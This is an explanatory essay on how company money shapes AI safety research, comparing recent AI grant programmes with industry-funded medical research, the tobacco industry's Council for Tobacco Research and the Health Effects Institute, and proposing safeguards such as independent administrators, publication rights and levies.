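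In a 2023 article in *Science*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported that industry worldwide spent more than $340 billion on AI in 2021, while US government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion. The comparison exaggerates the gap in research spending, since much of the industry money went on products and acquisitions. MIT Sloan quotes Thompson's conclusion that academics are getting "priced out" of deep learning, the method behind most modern AI. The three researchers worry about work that would benefit the public but earn no profit.

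Neither paper is about grants, which can reduce the dependence as well as deepen it. A professor with $50,000 of Tinker credits can run experiments that her university could not afford, but only the kind that Tinker supports. She could rent computers from any provider if she received the same amount in cash.

Data on how people use AI is a more serious problem, because grants don't usually include it. Strauss and colleagues list data that only the companies have, including users' conversations, reports of safety incidents and the results of internal tests. A psychologist can ask teenage volunteers to show her their chats, but she can't find out how often conversations about self-harm occur among all of a chatbot's young users unless the company gives her the records or publishes the figure. A funder can therefore welcome research on the harm caused by AI use and still decide, by granting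 or refusing access to data, which parts of that research are possible.

Theorists are much less exposed to a company cutting off their access. Business Today lists cryptography, game theory and computational complexity among the fields that the Alignment Project supports. A mathematician in one of these fields mainly needs time, so no company can stop her work by closing her account.

### What the company's reputation gains

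A company can benefit from a grant round even if it has no influence on the research. Nicholas Weber, of the University of Washington, complained to VentureBeat that the fairness programme let Amazon "piggyback" on NSF's peer review, which many scientists regard as the gold standard. He said Amazon should simply have given NSF the money.

Amazon had reason to want to be associated with fairness research, because MIT researchers had recently found that its Rekognition software sometimes could not reliably identify the sex of people with darker skin. Amazon disputed the finding. How much Amazon contributed to each project is hard to determine from public records. According to NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon*, the budgets in NSF's online award list include only the part that NSF paid.

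The timing of OpenAI's safety fellowship raised similar suspicions in 2026. The Next Web reports that OpenAI announced the fellowship on 6 April, hours after The New Yorker published a long investigation of the company. The magazine reported the closure of the two safety teams mentioned earlier, and also that OpenAI's tax filings no longer listed safety among its most significant activities. Ronan Farrow, one of the reporters, publicly pointed out the timing.

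OpenAI can't have designed the fellowship in response to that morning's article, because the programme already had application dates, research priorities and a place for fellows to work. But it could have chosen the day of the announcement, since reporters normally contact a company before publishing an investigation of it. The timing could have been a public relations decision or a coincidence. It isn't evidence about the quality of the fellows' research, and it is only weak evidence about grants because the programme is a fellowship.

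More importantly, The Next Web argues that outside fellows may not be a substitute for the teams that OpenAI closed. Fellows with API credits can't examine a model before release or argue with the people who want to release it, as a team inside the company can. If a company gains a reputation for caution from its grants while cutting its own safety staff, the public may end up less protected than before, even if every grant is well spent.

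### Would other funders ask different questions?

Blaming company money for the gaps in AI safety research requires showing that other funders would have supported different work. Philanthropic funders also have strong preferences. Strauss and colleagues attribute the neglect of everyday harms partly to commercial incentives and partly to concern about existential risk, the possibility that AI could cause human extinction or a similar catastrophe. They think this concern shaped research first in companies and then in universities. They don't test how much each cause contributed.

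Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution, which was larger than all the industry-funded rounds combined, was for alignment. Without company grants, outside research might have concentrated even more on the long-term control of AI. Company money added cybersecurity tests and a programme on teenagers. But philanthropies can fund a broad range of work too. The 2015 round, which no AI company ran, paid for work on autonomous weapons, economics and public policy as well as machine learning. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, one of the AI Safety Fund's philanthropic donors, helped pay for Strauss and colleagues' critique of corporate research.

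Companies do sometimes fund work far from their own plans. OpenAI justified its gift to the Alignment Project by citing ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organisation's roadmap", according to Business Today. Some of the winners fit that description, such as the economists who study how to design an AI system's memory. But UK AISI had chosen the topics before OpenAI's gift became public, so these projects are better evidence of the institute's priorities than of OpenAI's. They do show that OpenAI was willing to help fund topics it hadn't chosen.

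The sums are also too small to redirect the whole field. Myers found that scientists in American health research demand a great deal of extra money to change their subject even slightly. A grant of a few hundred thousand dollars is unlikely to turn a critic of AI companies into an alignment researcher. It is more likely to let someone who already works on a favoured topic hire two students, who then build their careers on it. This changes the field's agenda slowly, and comparing what the same professors studied before and after a grant would not reveal it.

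The effect could still be large in a narrow specialty. The $10 million multi-agent call would pay for ten projects at its maximum of $1 million, or 33 at $300,000. That would make little difference across AI safety as a whole, but far fewer people study how agents from different makers interact, and among them it could determine which problems the next group of doctoral students learns to work on.

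## What other company-funded research shows, and which safeguards help

Company grants for AI safety are too new and too few for anyone to measure their effect on results. Companies have paid for medical research for much longer, and researchers have compared thousands of medical studies according to who funded them.

### Results that favour the funder

In 2017 Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* by Lundh and colleagues. The review combines 75 papers, each comparing drug or device studies that manufacturers ran or funded with studies that had other funders. Together the papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

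Lundh and colleagues report their findings as risk ratios:

risk ratio = share of company-funded studies with a given feature ÷ share of other studies with it.

A ratio of 1 means no difference. The last column of the table assumes, for illustration, that 60 of every 100 studies with other funders had the feature.

| Feature | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers | Company-funded studies per 100 |
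|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results favour the product's effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 | 76 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 | 80 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 | Too uncertain |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 | 75 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 | 50 |

Company-funded studies did better than other studies on blinding (hiding who receives the treatment) and about as well on the other standard checks, so careless methods don't explain their favourable results. But their conclusions matched their own results less often, so someone who reads only the conclusion may think the results are more favourable than they are.

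A company can also get a good result without tampering with the data, by choosing an easy comparison. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview of company-funded trials, most of which compared a drug with a placebo, with another of the company's own drugs, or with a different dose of the same drug. Even a flawless trial of this kind may not show whether a competitor's drug works better.

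Lundh and colleagues conclude that company funding leads to more favourable results through biases that the standard checks miss. They rate the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness and low for conclusions. Companies may also pay for trials mainly when they have good reason to expect a drug to work, which would raise the ratio even if every trial were fair.

#### Does this apply to AI safety?

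The funder of a drug trial nearly always wants a result that favours the drug, but an AI company may want a study to find faults in its product. If a grantee finds a way around a model's safeguards, the company can fix the weakness before criminals find it. But if a psychologist studies whether a chatbot makes teenagers lonelier, the company would presumably like her to find that it doesn't. The drug evidence is therefore a better guide to OpenAI's teen grants than to the AI Safety Fund's cybersecurity projects. It has little bearing on a mathematician's theorem about human oversight, which doesn't evaluate a product.

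The effect may also be smaller in grant rounds, because Lundh and colleagues included studies that companies ran themselves, and a university team that designs its own project has more freedom than a company's employees. But AI research has fewer agreed measures of success than medicine, so researchers can more easily choose a flattering one.

A similar bias would be hard to detect in AI safety. If 60% of independently funded tests found a company's safeguard effective, compared with 76% of tests the company funded, a study would need about 130 tests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Alignment Project's first round and the AI Safety Fund's second round made 71 awards between them, and many of those don't test a product.

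### Questions that favour the funder

In 2018 Alice Fabbri and colleagues reviewed the evidence on whether company money changes which questions researchers study. They searched three databases for work published up to September 2017 and left out papers that dealt only with methods, results or conclusions. University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) describes the 36 articles they found, which used three kinds of evidence:

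- Nineteen articles compared the topics of studies with different funders. Companies favoured products and activities they could sell. Medical companies funded research on drugs and devices, while food companies funded research on single nutrients more than on whole diets.
- Seven drew on internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries. Companies had promoted research that supported their policy positions and protected them from lawsuits, and had used conferences and joint committees to interest outsiders in it.
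- Ten surveyed or interviewed researchers. Those with company money tended to move towards applied work with commercial uses. Researchers disagreed about whether companies should help to set agendas, and those who accepted company money tended to be more comfortable with it.

The internal documents are the best evidence of intent, and the topic counts show that the pattern is common. But they can't show what the same scientists would have studied without company money. Fabbri and colleagues grouped the studies by theme and did not calculate an average effect, so there is no figure for research agendas comparable to Lundh's 1.27.

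*Whose shoulders is health research standing on* cites several other researchers who argue that commercial ties have not significantly skewed academic agendas. It also warns that surveys can miss influences researchers don't notice. The document studies are uneven in coverage because lawsuits and leaks exposed only some industries. The European Environment Agency's chapter on tobacco similarly suggests that examples involving companies may be common partly because their documents came to light. The two reviews also share an author, Lisa Bero of the University of Sydney, so they are not entirely independent.

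Food research shows how sound studies can add up to a misleading picture. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a separate study, by Fabbri and colleagues, of projects funded by food companies. About 40% of the projects concerned physical activity, and only 10% concerned the consumption of highly processed food. Exercise does affect health, so each project may have been worthwhile, but a government that relied on this research would learn much more about exercise than about highly processed food. Only two funders, Coca-Cola and the Mars Center for Cocoa Health Science, had published enough detail to analyse.

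This evidence applies more directly to AI grants than the drug trials do, because grant funders choose research topics. An AI company that paid only for research on how users should protect themselves would be copying the food companies. However, the commercial motive is less harmful in AI when a company wants to sell a safer model, which customers and regulators also want.

Cigarette makers had no good way to fix the fault scientists had found in their product, so further evidence could only hurt them. AI companies can fix many of the faults that grantees find. Their motives most resemble those of the tobacco companies when a fault has no known fix, or when the finding could be used against them in court.

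### The Council for Tobacco Research

Seven cigarette companies and seven other tobacco businesses founded the Council's forerunner in January 1954, after early studies had linked smoking with lung cancer. They announced it in advertisements in 448 American newspapers and promised that disinterested experts would judge research proposals on their scientific merit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Favored Scientists Got Cigarette Firm Funding* (1994). The companies hired Robert Hockett, who became associate scientific director. He had been the first scientific director of the sugar industry's research foundation, which *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* says was set up in 1943 to fund research that supported the industry's position.

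The Council's main grant programme looked much like those of other science funders. Its last scientific director, Harmon McAllister, described it in *Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D*, written testimony for the tobacco companies in a lawsuit brought by the US government. Scientists at universities and hospitals applied, a board of scientific advisers rated the applications, and the scientific director made the final decision, usually following the board's advice. Between 1954 and 1999 the Council awarded 1,335 grants worth over $300 million, which led to at least 6,400 publications. In 1984 its advisers approved an application from Harold Varmus, who later won a Nobel Prize. He received $120,000 to study genes involved in cancer.

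McAllister had worked for the Council for more than 21 years and was testifying for its founders, so he had reasons to defend it. Even his account shows how much control the companies had. They appointed the Council's directors, who set its budget each year. Until 1991 every chairman was a retired tobacco executive. In 1978 the directors authorised the Council's lawyers to make sure the research stayed within the Council's legal powers. For several years afterwards, these lawyers reviewed some grant applications. McAllister understood that they also represented one or more of the companies.

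#### The special projects

From about 1966 the Council also paid for "special projects", which didn't go through the scientific advisers. A handwritten note by one of its presidents, which McAllister read to the court, describes the procedure:

1. Someone whom the note calls only "X" took a project and its cost to the Council, where the scientific director appraised it.
2. If the director approved, the person who had presented it sought approval from the participating companies' chief lawyers.
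3. Once the companies had approved, X arranged for the scientist to apply.
4. The Council checked with its scientific director, sent a letter of approval and asked the companies for the money.

The scientist therefore applied after the companies had decided to pay. The Council's files list 120 special projects, which cost about $18 million, compared with $317 million for all its other research. Its annual reports did not mention the special projects.

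In a leaked 1978 memo quoted by the Los Angeles Times, Ernest Pepples, the chief lawyer at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, wrote that the projects were partly meant to find scientists who might testify for the industry. In 1981 the Council rejected an application from Henry Rothschild of Louisiana State University, and the lawyers then funded his research on genetic and environmental causes of lung cancer. He later testified for the industry before Congress. Rothschild told the newspaper that there had been "no quid pro quo" and that he didn't think anyone had restricted his findings.

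*Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) appeared in a leading medical journal and concluded from the leaked documents that scientific merit had played little role in choosing the industry's outside projects. That seems too sweeping for the Council's main programme if McAllister described it accurately, but it fits the special projects well. As part of its case, the Department of Justice (2003) also set out evidence, firm by firm, that the companies had approved their lawyers' recommendations.

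#### Why the ordinary grants mattered too

The special projects took only about 5% of the Council's research money, but the other 95% was also useful to the companies. Pepples explained in 1978 that a cigarette maker needed to know the science but could not risk bad results from its own laboratory, because they might become evidence in a lawsuit. Independent research through the Council avoided this risk. The advisers did have real freedom, which alarmed Pepples when he discovered in 1977 that the Council was paying for tests of tobacco condensate on mice without the companies' knowledge.

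The main programme also favoured questions that posed little threat to cigarettes. In 1994 the Council's chairman, James Glenn, told Congress that no more than 10% of its grants had anything to do with smoking or tobacco. McAllister replied that Glenn was counting only work such as experiments with smoke and comparisons of smokers with nonsmokers, and that basic research on disease was relevant too. John Craighead, an adviser in 1976 and 1977, later testified that he had resigned because the Council paid too much attention to the basic causes of disease and too little to tobacco, though his resignation letter mentioned only other commitments.

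The ordinary grants therefore passed several common tests of whether company-funded research is independent. Outside scientists ranked the applications, grantees published in good journals, and the Council listed their work every year. The companies could still point to hundreds of millions of dollars of respectable research, most of which was not directly about their product. Peer reviewers pick the best applications, but they can't correct for a programme that attracts or favours the wrong questions.

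Legal settlements in 1998 required the companies to close the Council. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* adds that a court ruling in 2006 barred American tobacco companies from rebuilding it in another form.

### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute (HEI), a nonprofit in Boston, studies air pollution with money from the US government and vehicle makers. In 1977 the Clean Air Act required vehicle companies to test the health effects of their emissions. The companies had poor relations with their regulator, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and the two sides produced "dueling, defensive science", as the institute recalls in *Building Trusted Science To Inform Often Controversial Decisions*. The head of the EPA and the companies' chief executives looked for an alternative, and the institute opened in 1980.

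It differed from the Council for Tobacco Research at each step between the money and the published result:

1. The tobacco companies paid for all of the Council's work. Heierbacher (2010), in *Health Effects Institute (United States)*, reports that HEI gets half of its core funds from the EPA and half from the vehicle industry. Vehicle makers can't shut it down on their own, though losing half its core income would be a serious blow.
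2. The tobacco companies set the Council's budget every year. HEI can plan further ahead with at least part of its money, since the EPA awarded it $25 million for 2015 to 2020, according to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019).
3. Company representatives sat on the Council's board. HEI has an independent board and expert committees for research and for review.
4. Company lawyers chose some of the Council's projects. HEI's structure has no equivalent role for its funders' lawyers.
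5. The Council told the public about its ordinary grants and left out the special projects. HEI's charter requires it to give its results to the public and to interested government agencies, as EPA's *Health Effect Institute (HEI)* (2020) explains.

No AI safety round is known to have a separate review committee like the Health Effects Institute's. Most funders leave it to journals to judge finished work, and researchers may never submit a disappointing study. An institute that evaluates the work it has paid for can publish a weak or awkward result and explain how far to trust it. By its own count, the Health Effects Institute has funded more than 390 projects and published over 275 reports.

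#### Criticism of the institute

HEI was slow to produce results. When Congress's audit office, the GAO, reviewed it in 1986, six years after it opened, HEI had completed only four projects and had 49 under way at an estimated cost of $15 million (*Air Quality Standards*). Health research takes time, and a new institute first has to hire staff and write its rules. But an AI safety institute that slow would be reporting on models that were no longer in use.

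Much of the praise for HEI comes from organizations with a stake in it. HEI's *Energy Research Program* (2025) describes the institute's research as credible and influential, and the EPA, which pays for half of its core work, calls its science impartial. The EPA isn't neutral either, since a regulator may want evidence that supports its rules. Like a pooled fund, equal funding offers little protection when a question is awkward for both funders, such as whether the regulator has failed to enforce its own limits.

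HEI also accepts money from other organisations for particular programmes and for what it, too, calls "special projects". These are a concern only if a funder can buy a study that bypasses the committees that usually choose and review the work. Anyone who copies the model for AI should settle in the founding rules whether funders can do this.

A more basic objection is that governments shouldn't form partnerships with companies whose products cause harm. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes how people working on tobacco control abandoned such partnerships after internal documents revealed what the companies had used them for. According to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, the National Cancer Institute invited tobacco companies in the late 1960s to help plan research on a less hazardous cigarette because it believed they had expertise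 it lacked. AI safety funders give much the same reason for consulting AI companies. The objection applies less to HEI than to the cancer institute, because vehicle makers can build cleaner engines and the law was already forcing them to deal with emissions.

### Eight safeguards

A grant programme can adopt parts of HEI's design without founding a new institute. The table lists the main safeguards, their costs, and examples from the AI programmes already described.

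| Safeguard | Influence it blocks | What it costs | Which AI safety programme has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent administrator | Company staff write the call or appoint the reviewers | Fees, and less use of the companies' knowledge | Alignment Project; AI Safety Fund until June 2025 |
| Money committed in advance | Fear that the funder will stop paying after a bad result | It is harder to end a failing project | None in full; multi-agent grantees can ask for more at the start |
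| No funder vote | A company rejects a project it dislikes | Companies may give less | No current round is known to ban it; the earlier NSF–Amazon programme on AI fairness did |
| Free right to publish | A company blocks or delays bad news | Dangerous details need a separate check | Alignment Project grants paid by the UK government |
| Public lists of applications and awards | A funder quietly avoids a subject | Staff time, and some loss of privacy | Awards: AI Safety Fund's second round, Alignment Project, OpenAI policy grants; applications: none |
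| Guaranteed model access | A company withholds what a study needs | Security risks and engineers' time | None beyond public tools |
| Legal protection for good-faith testing | A company closes a tester's account or sues | Attackers may pose as researchers | None announced |
| Compulsory levies in place of gifts | Companies threaten to withdraw, or gain credit for generosity | A new law, and more power for the government | None |

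#### Closing the side doors

The Council for Tobacco Research had scientific reviewers, grantees who published their work and public lists of its ordinary grants, but its special projects bypassed the reviewers and were left off the lists. Any safeguard should therefore cover all of a programme's money. The AI Safety Fund's first grants went to researchers it had approached directly, which is a reasonable way to start quickly. The fund should report such grants separately from competitive ones and explain who suggested each recipient.

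An independent administrator and a ban on funder votes work best together. A company with a vote can still reject a proposal it fears, even if someone else runs the programme, and a company that runs the programme can choose reviewers who will reject the proposal for it. The panel can still consult the company, which addresses the usual objection that companies know their models better than anyone else. It can send the company factual questions and keep the answers on file. For example, an engineer could tell the panel that an experiment won't run on the company's service, but would not score the proposal.

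The administrator has to last as long as the grants do. When Meridian, the AI Safety Fund's outside administrator, closed in 2025, the companies' own association took over the fund. A fund could name a second outside administrator in its first contract, to replace the original if it fails.

#### Paying first, publishing freely

A company can commit its money by paying the administrator a round's whole budget before seeing any applications. The administrator, not the company, should then decide whether a project has failed badly enough to lose the rest of its grant. When the Council for Tobacco Research shut down, it gave every current grantee the full three years of support. The UK government's standard contract for the Alignment Project gives grantees less security, since either side can end a grant with 30 working days' notice.

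A right to publish needs an exception for information that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network. The company shouldn't decide when the exception applies, because it could call an embarrassing result dangerous. An outside board could decide within, say, 60 days and hold back only the dangerous details. The company could comment on a draft in the meantime, but readers should be told if it does. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* argues that journals should require authors to disclose who funded a study and what part the funder played in conducting it and writing it up.

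Publishing how many people applied and won in each subject is probably the safeguard that takes the least work, and it would show whether a panel had avoided a subject. At ten minutes per application, an administrator would need about 17 hours to sort the AI Safety Fund's 100 applications by subject and 133 hours to sort the Alignment Project's 800. Bero calls for disclosure of companies' role in promoting some questions and discouraging others, according to the University of Sydney's account of Fabbri's review. For a grant round, that would mean publishing which company employees commented on the list of topics and what they asked to change.

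#### Access and permission

Model access lets a researcher run her tests, but it doesn't protect her legally. If she gets a model to produce something forbidden, she may be breaking the company's terms of use, and the company could close her account even if her grant is safe. Legal protection would be a promise by the company not to punish testers who follow agreed rules, such as reporting a serious flaw privately before publishing it.

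A company can make this promise in a few paragraphs, but the promise can't stop a public prosecutor or another company from taking action, so full protection would need legislation. Guaranteeing access to unreleased models is much harder, because a password stolen from an outside researcher could expose a valuable model. The company could reduce that risk by letting researchers work on its own computers, as long as its staff couldn't read their notes or cut them off when they found something.

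#### Levies

A compulsory levy would remove the need to keep donors happy, because no company could stop paying over a study it disliked. Companies also couldn't present their payments as gifts. If AI companies with combined yearly revenue of $100 billion paid 0.1% of it, the levy would raise $100 million a year, about four times the yearly average of all the grant rounds since 2023.

Companies may offer larger voluntary grants to avoid such a law. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a similar tactic by tobacco companies, which used voluntary agreements on marketing and pack labels to prevent binding rules and gain credibility with governments, despite knowing the agreements were ineffective. AI companies may have better intentions, but a government can't easily tell, and it has less reason to legislate once companies are giving the grants.

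Sharing costs by formula doesn't make a programme independent. The cigarette companies split the cost of the Council's main grants by market share, as a levy might, but set the total themselves each year. Under a real levy, parliament would set the rate and a separate body would spend the money. That body shouldn't be a ministry trying to attract AI investment, because it might avoid many of the same questions as the companies. An independent board like HEI's would be better, with a fixed term and a duty to publish its reasons for choosing each topic.
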